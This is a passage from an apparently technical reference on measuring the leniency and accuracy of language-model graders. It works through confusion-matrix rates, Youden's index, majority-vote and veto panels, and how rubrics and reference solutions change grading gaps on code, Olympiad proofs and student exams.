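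The effect of adding examples to the prompt supports that reading. When the researchers added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, GPT-5's accuracy on true 5s rose from 22% to 52%, while its accuracy on true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tried removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, but this reduced accuracy on true 5s to 5%.

The study counted a score of 3 or lower as a sign of cognitive impairment. The most common errors at the ends of the scale, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4, don't cross that cut-off, so they wouldn't change the screening result. They would matter to a doctor who used the exact score to judge how severe a patient's impairment was or to track it from year to year.

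## Counting wrong approvals of code and short answers

Many model graders give a verdict instead of a mark, such as whether a program works or whether an answer to a trivia question is right. Comparing the model's verdict with the experts' gives four possible outcomes for each work, and counting them shows whether the grader is lenient. Suppose experts and a model judge the same 1,000 works, and the experts pass 900.

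| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 864 | 75 |
| Model fails | 36 | 25 |

The true positive rate is the share of good work that the model passes, which is 864 / 900 = 0.96. The true negative rate is the share of bad work that it fails, which is 25 / 100 = 0.25. The other 75 pieces of bad work are wrong approvals.

The model agrees with the experts on 889 works, so its accuracy is 88.9%. That sounds respectable, but a grader that passed everything would get 90%. Accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by how much good and bad work there is:

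accuracy = share of good work × true positive rate + share of bad work × true negative rate

When 90% of the work is good, the true negative rate makes up only a tenth of the accuracy. The same grader looks very different on weaker batches:

| Good work | Grader passes | Accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Share of passes that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
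| 50% | 86% | 61% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 77% | 32% | 10% | 12% |

The grader overstates the pass rate by 4 points when 90% of the work is good and by 67 points when 10% is good. A developer who checks a grader on a strong system's answers and then uses it on a weak system could badly overestimate the weak system's pass rate.

Measuring the true negative rate also takes many expert grades, because only bad works count toward it. Estimating a rate of 0.25 to within 10 points takes about 72 bad works. If 90% of works are good, experts would have to grade about 720 random works to find that many. Taking more works from weaker students or systems reduces the number experts must grade, but it assumes that the grader catches their mistakes as often as everyone else's.

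### How wrong approvals shrink differences

The share of work that the grader passes is the good work it passes plus the bad work it passes:

reported pass rate = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − true negative rate)

Rearranging gives a straight line:

reported pass rate = (1 − true negative rate) + J × true share

Here, J is Youden's index, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. The line is the linear model from the start of this reference, with the wrong-approval rate as the intercept a and J as the slope b. A researcher with expert grades for a sample of the work can estimate a and b, then use them to calculate the true share of good work from the reported pass rate.

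For the grader in the example, J is 0.21 and the line is 0.75 + 0.21 × true share. If one system gets 90% of its answers right and another gets 80%, the grader approves 93.9% and 91.8% of their answers. The difference shrinks from 10 points to about 2, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about twelve times as many answers as with perfect verdicts.

The grader still ranks the two systems correctly, but only because its error rates are the same for both. If the weaker system's mistakes were more plausible and the grader passed 95% of them, the weaker system would have a reported pass rate of 95.8% and rank above the stronger one.

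### A model of lenient guessing

In the leniency model from Thakur and colleagues, a grader judges correctly with probability P_c and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability P₊, so

true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

1 − true negative rate = (1 − P_c) × P₊

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves P_c on its own, so P_c equals J. Then

P₊ = (1 − true negative rate) / (1 − J)

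For the example grader, P_c is 0.21 and P₊ is 0.75 / 0.79, or about 0.95.

The algebra in the paper's appendix is correct, but its labels are misleading. What it calls the true positive and true negative rates are shares of all answers, and its formulas divide them by the shares of right and wrong answers to get the usual rates. Entering the usual rates directly gives wrong results. With 90% of the work good, the example grader's P_c would be 2.57, but a probability can't exceed 1.

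The model has two unknowns and two rates to fit, so it fits any grader with a J between 0 and 1. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the grader guesses. P₊ also measures only whether the errors lean toward approval or rejection, not how common they are. An excellent grader that passed 99.9% of good work and 1.9% of bad work would also have a P₊ of 0.95.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the graders date from 2024 or earlier. P_c ranged from 0.38 for Gemma 2B to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 70B, and P₊ was at least 0.69 for ten of the eleven models. The exception was JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for grading, with a P₊ of 0.19. That figure is probably a mistake, because it implies that JudgeLM passed about 54% of the answers on average, while the paper's table of scores shows about 75%. A P₊ of 0.81 would fit the scores much better.

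The scores also show that a grader's error rates can differ between systems. If GPT-4 Turbo's error rates were the same for every system, it would overstate the accuracy of any system below its break-even point of 69%. Four of the nine systems were below that point, but it understated the accuracy of three of them.

One likely reason is that systems make different kinds of mistakes. Thakur and colleagues sorted one small model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of the incomplete ones, such as "December" for "December 20". A system that tends to give incomplete answers would get many more wrong approvals than one that confuses names.

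### Fourteen graders of programming feedback

The example's error rates are close to those of real graders. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether every model's comments were valid, so the models graded the feedback rather than the students' code. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.6% invalid, usually because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

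Most of the graders had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 83.8% and 53.5%. It was better at separating valid from invalid comments, with a J of 0.37 compared with 0.21 for a grader at 96% and 25%. But its accuracy was lower, at about 82% compared with 91%, because nearly all the comments were valid and it rejected too many of them.

Gemini was also severe overall. Based on its rates, it would accept about 81% of comments when experts accept 92%, while a grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would accept 94%. The largest error by any grader on the six labelled systems was also an underestimate. The grader estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%. Jain and colleagues conclude that model graders are too agreeable. Most of them do accept too many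 bad comments, but the worst errors in the overall pass rate were underestimates.

The prompt may have made the models more agreeable by attributing the comments to a teaching assistant, although it warned that the comments might be invalid. Attributing the same comments to another student would show whether the models were deferring to authority.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Taking a majority vote can make these errors more common, because it strengthens whatever tendency most of the graders share. Suppose each grader independently rejects a bad comment with probability 0.25. A majority of three would reject it only 16% of the time. With fourteen graders and a rule that eight must approve, the panel would reject it only 4% of the time. The larger panel is more lenient because each grader is more likely than not to approve bad work.

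The actual majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments, compared with the 4% expected if the graders' errors had been independent. The vote did better because some bad comments were obvious to most graders. But all fourteen graders missed between 26% and 29% of the same invalid comments (the paper gives both figures), compared with about 2% under independence, and no voting rule can catch comments that every grader approved.

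Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this kind of overlap on a different task. It uses the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between graders' errors)

where k is the number of graders. Nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set.

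Running one model several times is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and found error correlations of at least 0.94 between repeated runs of the same Qwen3 model. Five votes with a correlation of 0.94 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with a single run and 48.2% with a majority vote of five runs.

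Jain and colleagues got better results from a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the fourteen graders reject it. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and kept the true positive rate at 95.5%. The largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. Before the researchers repaired malformed replies, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, because a grader whose verdict was missing was counted as not approving the comment.

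The veto still passes more than two-thirds of the bad comments. Its estimates are close to the truth mainly because its errors nearly cancel out, with wrong approvals adding about 5 points to the pass rate and wrong rejections removing about 4. That balance depends on the share of valid comments. If only half were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the veto would pass 82% of all comments. The researchers also chose the threshold of four using the same labelled data, so it may work less well on new systems.

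The other method estimates each grader's error rates and corrects for them. It applies the straight-line formula to all 196 combinations of feedback-writer and grader and searches for the true shares and error rates that best reproduce the observed pass rates while staying close to the expert labels. The labels are essential because good systems with accurate graders can produce the same pass rates as worse systems with lenient graders. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

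With labels for five systems, the regression predicted the share of valid comments for the sixth with an average error of 1.2 points. The paper calls this twice as good as the best panel, but the panel's 2.8 points seems to be the largest of six errors rather than the average. A fairer benchmark ignores the graders and predicts each system's share from the average of the other five. The six systems were so similar that this benchmark's average error is only 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that, which is useful but less impressive than 1.2 points sounds. A test on much weaker systems would be more informative.

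### A panel that judged programs

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs by other models without running the code. Shu compared their judgments with the results of a full set of automated tests instead of expert grades, and 80.4% of the programs passed the tests. The last three columns of the table are calculated from that pass rate and the two columns before them.

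| Grader | Programs rejected | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Turbo | 10.5% | 87.2% | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.5% | 80.4% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.1% | 73.7% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-max | 29.2% | 72.8% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 64.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
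| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Six of the seven graders were severe, because they rejected more than 19.6% of the programs, the share that failed the tests. GLM-5-Turbo was the only lenient grader, and the only one more accurate than a grader that passed every program.

Such a high share of the programs were correct that leniency raised accuracy sharply, and the correlation between accuracy and the rejection rate was −0.99. The correlation between J and the rejection rate was −0.61, so the more lenient graders were somewhat better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but by much less than their accuracy suggests. Kimi K2.6 had the highest J. If only 10% of the programs had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, Doubao-Seed-1.6 would have moved from last place to first in accuracy, at 76%, and GLM-5-Turbo would have come last, at 49%.

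The majority vote of all seven was right 82.4% of the time, less often than GLM-5-Turbo alone. It was much less reliable when the graders split 4–3, which happened on 16.2% of the programs:

| | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of 4–3 | 33.7% | 53.6% | 0.13 |
| All other votes | 7.5% | 39.1% | 0.53 |

Wrong rejections rose more sharply than wrong approvals on close votes. Shu thinks this is partly because the panel had more strict graders than lenient ones, so the strict graders' shared errors decided more of the close cases. The panel made 370 of its 569 errors when at least five graders agreed, so wider agreement didn't guarantee a correct verdict either.

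### Models' and instructors' marks on student programs

Instructors usually give partial credit for programs, so studies of student code report signed gaps in marks more often than error rates. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used two university exams in which students wrote code. The computer-vision exam had 570 students and 35 marks, and the machine-learning exam had 1,038 students and about 65 marks. Two people independently marked every student's work, and the researchers compared the models' marks with the average of the two human marks.

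The same models were much more lenient on the machine-learning exam than on the computer-vision exam. With a neutral prompt, none of 17 open-weight models averaged more than 1.68 marks too many on the computer-vision exam, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 7.35 too few. On the machine-learning exam, 15 of the 17 were lenient, and Qwen3-Coder-480B averaged 9.52 marks too many.

Some of this may be because Llama 3.1 8B compresses its marks into a narrow range. On a held-out part of both exams, human graders gave the computer-vision students an average of about 72% and the machine-learning students about 48%. Llama gave averages of 57% and 62%, respectively. A grader that gave everyone about 60% would also be severe on the first exam and lenient on the second. On the computer-vision exam, Llama's marks had a standard deviation of only 2.1, compared with 8.0 for the human averages.

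Some commercial models did much better. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no average gap on the computer-vision exam, and its mean absolute error of 1.64 marks was smaller than the average difference of 2.61 between the two human markers. That comparison favours the model, because it was measured against the average of the two markers, which is less noisy than one person's mark. But Gemini also did better than a human marker when compared with each person separately. GPT-5.4 marked the same exam too severely, by 4.45 marks.

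The researchers then told the models to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score, and give no partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly. On the computer-vision exam, this made all 17 open-weight models less accurate, and three of them gave all or nearly all of the students zero. None could run the code, so they had to guess whether it worked. On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction made seven models more accurate because it offset some of their leniency.

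Training on human marks was more dependable. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams. On students who weren't in the training data, the average gaps ranged from −5.9 to +9.5 marks before fine-tuning and from +0.2 to +0.9 afterwards. The harsh instructions had little effect on the fine-tuned models. Both exams came from one university, so it isn't clear whether the improvement would extend to another institution's marking standards.

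*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports the most severe marks. Seven models marked 56 data-science projects, for which undergraduates had written both the code and a short paper. Alexander compared the models' marks with teaching assistants' marks out of 100.

| Grader | Average gap | Mean absolute error | Correlation with assistants |
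|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

GPT-6 Sol's average gap and mean absolute error are the same size, so it marked essentially every project lower than the assistant did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest average gap but the lowest correlation, so it was the worst at judging individual projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest average gap and the highest correlation.

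These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they don't prove that the models misapplied the rubric. The teaching assistants may have made allowances for beginners or given the benefit of the doubt where the rubric was strict. The models also had no record of whether the projects' code ran. Having a second group of assistants mark the projects, and giving the models that record, would help separate these explanations.

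*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 programming students in which the model graded more conservatively than people and its marks did not correlate significantly with theirs. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested GPT and Grok on 180 submissions to a graduate software-engineering course. Marking many submissions in one continuous conversation made the models' grading drift away from the human marks, and simple ways of combining the two models didn't bring it closer.

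A course can grade written answers by giving a separate pass/fail verdict on each rubric criterion. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) did this with 670 answers from a bioinformatics course and used the average difference in criteria met to tell lenient models from strict ones. Counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately for each criterion would be more informative, because the two can cancel out in the average.

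### When tests can replace the expert

If the only question is whether a program produces the right output, running it against a thorough set of tests is usually better than asking a model or a person to read it. Testing was also faster in Shu's experiment, where running a program took 49 milliseconds and getting a model's verdict took 5.7 seconds.

Running the code is especially useful when a correct program takes an unexpected approach. One problem was to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. A model solved it with a short formula, and its program passed every test, but the panel rejected it 4–3, partly because one grader had derived a different, incorrect formula.

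But a weak set of tests is also a lenient grader. Shu also judged the programs using only a fifth of the tests. This partial set could never reject a program that passed the full set, so its true positive rate was 1 and all its errors were wrong approvals. Its accuracy was 87.6%, higher than any model's. The wrong approvals made up 12.4% of all the programs and about 63% of the incorrect ones. Its J was only 0.37, lower than that of three of the seven models.

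On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, a subset with a fifth of the tests was 99.3% accurate and passed only about 2% of the incorrect programs. How many bugs a subset misses therefore depends heavily on the tests and the problems. The full set can miss bugs too, but Shu couldn't detect those because the study treated the full set's results as correct. A faulty checker can also reject correct work, and Shu left out one problem for that reason.

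Most ordinary tests check only a program's output. They can't show whether the code is readable, whether a student with one small bug deserves most of the marks, or whether a data analysis that runs without errors answers the intended question. Where those things count towards the mark, a language model's grades still have to be compared with expert grades.

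## How rubrics and reference solutions change the gap

When tests can't determine the mark, the people running a model grader can still give it a rubric, a reference solution or both. To find out how these materials affect leniency, a researcher has the same model grade the same works several times with different materials. The full design has four conditions: no materials, a rubric, a reference solution, and both. The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, and so does the rubric's layout, because even the order in which it lists the marks can change the scores.

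The expert grades are the same in every condition, so they cancel out of the comparison:

change in average gap = average score with the materials − average score without them

Without expert grades, a researcher can measure how much a rubric lowers the scores but can't tell whether the lower scores are more accurate or too harsh.

### Missing an error and undercharging for it

A grader may overrate flawed work because it misses an error, or because it notices the error and takes off too few marks. If each work has one error and the grader never objects to anything correct, then

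average gap = experts' deduction − share of errors found × grader's deduction per error found

Suppose experts take off 4 marks for each error. Without a rubric or reference solution, the grader finds half of the errors and takes off 1 mark for each one it finds. A reference solution raises the share it finds to 80%, and a rubric raises its deduction for each of those errors to 4 marks.

| Materials | Errors found | Deduction per error found | Average gap |
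|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | +3.5 |
| Reference solution | 80% | 1 | +3.2 |
| Rubric | 50% | 4 | +2.0 |
| Both | 80% | 4 | +0.8 |

Giving the grader only the reference solution reduces leniency by just 0.3 marks, because the grader deducts so few marks for the extra errors it finds. When the grader already has the rubric, adding the same reference solution reduces leniency by 1.2 marks.

In practice, the roles of rubrics and reference solutions overlap. A rubric can tell a grader where to look for errors, and a reference solution can show how much of an argument is missing. It therefore helps to read the grader's comments on work whose errors are known, either because experts marked them or someone inserted them deliberately. If the comments name the error and the mark is still too high, the grader deducted too little for it.

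Mathematical proofs are useful for studying both failures. Olympiad graders give partial credit, usually out of 7, and most attempts at hard problems earn very few points, so a lenient grader can score them far too high.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

An early study found severe leniency in language-model graders that had both rubrics and reference solutions. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven AI systems attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Two experts independently marked every solution. All the experts had been on a national Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

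The experts wrote a marking scheme for each problem. On Problem 1, for example, a solution earned 1 point for a formula for each digit of a number, 3 for a key rearrangement of that formula, 2 for bounding the result and 1 for finishing the proof. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 then marked the same solutions, using the experts' scheme, a verified solution and a graded example. The table shows each system's average total out of 42, with the signed gap in brackets.

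| System that wrote the proofs | Experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 (−0.6) | 18.4 (+5.8) | 15.2 (+2.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 (+3.5) | 19.6 (+9.3) | 19.3 (+9.0) |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 (+4.1) | 20.4 (+11.3) | 21.8 (+12.7) |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 (+7.9) | 21.3 (+13.3) | 23.3 (+15.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 (+4.4) | 19.3 (+17.3) | 14.9 (+12.9) |
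| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 (+3.1) | 15.1 (+13.1) | 9.1 (+7.1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 (+2.6) | 10.5 (+8.7) | 14.1 (+12.3) |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 (+0.5) | 19.0 (+17.5) | 18.4 (+16.9) |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 (+5.9) | 23.8 (+22.6) | 18.8 (+17.6) |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 (+11.6) | 19.3 (+18.1) | 21.0 (+19.8) |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 (+10.2) | 19.5 (+18.6) | 17.1 (+16.2) |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.4 (+4.8) | 18.7 (+14.1) | 17.5 (+12.9) |

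All three graders were lenient on average, and o3-mini's average gap was a third of the available marks. The inflation also varied widely between systems. o3-mini added 5.8 points to the best system's total and 22.6 to QwQ's, which moved QwQ from near the bottom of the experts' ranking to the top of o3-mini's. The experts scored the four best systems 8.5 points higher than the other seven on average. That lead was 6.7 points under o4-mini, 3.7 under Claude and only 1.9 under o3-mini, so subtracting a constant from o3-mini's totals would not have corrected them.

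o4-mini was the most accurate of the three, but its average gap was about +8.5 on the four OpenAI systems and +2.8 on the others. Petrov and colleagues conclude that it favoured OpenAI's answers. Another possibility is that it rewarded clear writing. The human graders found the solutions by o1-pro and o3-mini unusually clear, and those two systems had the largest gaps. Rewriting every solution in the same style before grading would help to separate these explanations.

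Petrov and colleagues didn't run the graders without the grading scheme and reference solution, so the study can't show how much these materials helped. It shows only that three models from early 2025 were still severely lenient on six problems when they had both.

### Adding a reference solution, then a rubric

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) came much closer to the controlled comparison. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded two collections of AI-written proofs that people had already graded. One contained 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The other came from MathArena, a website that publishes human-graded AI solutions, and covered the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad.

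In the simplest condition, the model got only a short description of each mark from 0 ("no progress") to 7 ("perfect"). In another, it also got a correct solution that took a similar approach to the one it was grading. In the full workflow, it broke that correct solution into its main ideas, divided the 7 points among them to make a rubric, and graded with that rubric. No condition used a rubric without a reference solution.

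The paper reports several agreement statistics but no average signed gap. However, four of its figures are enough to work one out: the root-mean-square error, the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the correlation, and the standard deviation of the human marks. For the MathArena proofs without materials, the calculation goes as follows:

- The error is 2.745, so the average squared gap is 7.54.
- QWK is 0.359, so pairing scores and marks at random would give an average squared gap of 7.54 / (1 − 0.359) = 11.76.
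- Half the difference between 11.76 and 7.54 is the covariance, 2.11.
- Dividing the covariance by the correlation (0.665) and by the human standard deviation (2.42) gives the standard deviation of the model's scores, 1.31.
- Subtracting both variances from 11.76 leaves the square of the average gap, 4.18, so the average gap is about 2.0 points.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of the human marks gives the slope, 0.36. The same steps give rough values for the other conditions:

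| Materials | MathArena: correlation | Average gap | Slope | IMO shortlist: correlation | Average gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Reference solution | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Reference solution and rubric | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.79 |

The calculation gives the size of the gap but not its sign. The paper's charts show that without a rubric or reference solution, the model overrated proofs worth 0 to 4 points and marked better ones fairly accurately, so the gap was clearly positive. The model almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs worth 0.

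The reference solution improved the correlation but barely changed the leniency. Adding the rubric raised the correlation only slightly, but it halved the average gap and removed much of the compression. These results are consistent with the reference solution helping the model recognise the better proofs and the rubric showing it how much to deduct from the others. They don't establish that explanation, because a correlation doesn't measure how many errors the model found, and a rubric alone might have worked equally well.

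The extra computation in the full workflow probably didn't cause the improvement. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged repeated runs of the simpler graders on the shortlist proofs, the results didn't consistently improve. On MathArena, the true leniency without materials is probably above 2.0 points, because the researchers kept only about 14% of the proofs with a human mark of zero, and the model overrated proofs with low marks the most.

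How the model divided the points also mattered. On MathArena, the basic rubric had a mean absolute error of 1.49 points. Giving more points to ideas that are harder to think of reduced it to 1.33, and giving points for each intermediate result proved reduced it to 1.26. Combining the two brought it back up to 1.50.

### Pass/fail verdicts on proofs

A reference solution seems to matter even less when the grader only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 AI-written proofs, which 13 experts labelled correct or incorrect. The researchers tested model graders on 292 of the proofs, with and without giving them a correct solution to the problem. The table shows how often six of the graders matched the expert label.

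| Grader | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| OPC-R1-8B (trained on the experts' labels) | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B (the same small model before that training) | 70.7% | 75.4% |

Across the eight graders tested both with and without the reference solution, the solution raised accuracy by an average of only 1 point, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

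GPT-5 was close to human accuracy. When two experts labelled the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each expert was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. On the same assumption, GPT-5's true accuracy was about 94%. This assumption may slightly favour the models, because for most of the project the experts saw a summary of possible problems written by o4-mini. The summaries contained no verdict, and the experts' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly once they began seeing the summaries.

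Accuracy alone can't show whether the remaining errors were lenient. 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have been 64% accurate, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

These results are compatible with the leniency in *RefGrader*. Without any materials, Gemini 2.5 Pro already separated complete proofs from incomplete ones, and most of its inflation was in the partial credit it gave to the incomplete ones. Raising a worthless proof's score from 0 to 3 doesn't change its verdict when a pass requires 6 or 7. Dekoninck and colleagues say their graders did so much better than those in the USAMO study partly because the USAMO graders had the harder task of awarding points. They also credit newer models, more problems and more carefully written prompts.

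### Accurate averages and inaccurate marks

Comparing averages can also make a grader look good. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks with experts' marks on 840 solutions by 14 AI systems to the 60 Olympiad-style proof problems in IMO-ProofBench. Gemini had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The systems' average marks from Gemini and from the experts correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

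These correlations are weak evidence about the grading of single proofs and no evidence about leniency. Each average covers 30 problems, which shrinks independent random errors in the marks by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The 14 systems were also easy to rank, since the experts gave them from 3% to 66% of the available points on the advanced problems.

On individual proofs, the grader most often confused work that deserved no credit with work that deserved a little. It was too lenient when it missed some high-level logical errors, but it was also too harsh on some correct proofs that took an unusual approach.

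The same paper tested graders without reference solutions or guidelines on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded proofs divided almost equally among four levels of quality. The most accurate grader, o3, chose the right level for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%, while guessing would give 25%. Luong and colleagues point out that the high correlations came from a grader that had these materials, and that they were measured on averages rather than single proofs. The difference in results therefore can't be credited to the materials alone. Running the same grader on these 1,000 proofs with the materials would show how much they contribute.

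Grading was much more accurate when the reference contained everything the grader needed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro only had to compare a final answer with the correct one, it approved 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

### Students' exam answers

All of those proofs came from AI systems. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) tested four graders on 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real mathematics exams. Every grader had a reference solution and a rubric that gave marks for each step. Experts and the graders also marked 224 AI-written answers to the same 14 problems.

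| Grader | Same mark as the expert, students | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every grader was less accurate on the students' answers than on the AI-written ones, though the difference was small for DeepSeek. Human disagreement can't explain the errors. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers with the same rubric, 82% of the marks matched the first person's and none differed by 2 or more.

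The paper reports the size of the errors but not their average direction, so it doesn't establish that the graders were lenient overall. However, the errors it describes in detail are all lenient. In four published examples, Gemini gave 5 to 9 marks too many out of 14.

In two of those examples, Gemini identified the main error but did not deduct enough marks for it. In one, the student had replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini called this a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the wrong formula. It awarded 11 marks, while the expert awarded 2.

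Disagreements like this were common. Of 64 answers on which Gemini was off by 2 or more, the researchers attributed 41% to how heavily it penalised a mistake, 31% to gaps in the logic and 28% to skipped steps or unusual presentation. A reference solution would do little for a grader that has already found the mistake. The rubric should have helped, but awarding marks for each step doesn't settle how many marks a student can earn after a serious error. Some markers would give credit for later work, but the experts in this study evidently didn't.

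Mao and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, and none made large errors less common. Gemini's rate of large errors rose from 28.7% to 33.9% when it was told to continue the student's unclear reasoning before scoring it, and to 34.8% with an explicit checking step. A more promising test would be a rubric that states which errors rule out any further credit. The researchers also rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a standard style, and 89% of them were still off by at least 2 marks. The small improvement may be partly regression to the mean, since they had picked those answers for their large grading errors.

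### Taking the rubric away

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) tested the effect of removing marking materials, using questions from Taiwanese national exams. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote and graded the answers. For 12 of the questions, all six graders marked the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

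| Materials | Change in average score (% of full marks) | Agreement among the graders |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, including the official answer | – | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | +1.6 | 0.888 |
| Neither | +7.4 | 0.628 |

The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation measures agreement, and it falls both when graders disagree and when answers get similar scores. Without any materials, the scores for the typical question kept only 68% of their original spread, so this narrowing explains part of the lower agreement.

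The official answer mattered most on questions that the graders couldn't solve on their own. Without it, a mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread, while questions that required it kept only 30% to 36%. The graders seem to have failed to find the errors in answers to those questions.

In *RefGrader*, by contrast, a reference solution alone didn't reduce leniency. A likely reason for the difference is that an error in a short exam answer nearly determines the mark, while a grader that finds an error in a proof still has to decide how much credit the rest deserves.

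The experiment measures the effect of the materials well. Scores without them were 7.4 points higher than scores with the full rubric. But no person marked any of the answers, so nobody knows how far either set of scores was from what an examiner would give. As a partial check, Lin had the graders mark blank answers and, where they existed, the official answers. With the full rubric, the blank answers always got zero and the official ones averaged 99%. That shows the graders were accurate at both ends of the scale, but leniency usually affects answers in between.

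Removing the official answers changed nothing for three of the 12 questions, which were essays without one. The average effect on the other nine was probably larger than the table suggests.

### Whether small graders are enough

Lin concludes that a small model can grade as well as a large one if it has a rubric. On a typical answer, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 differed from the smaller models' consensus by only 3% to 4% of full marks. Raising a grader's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by less than 1% of full marks.

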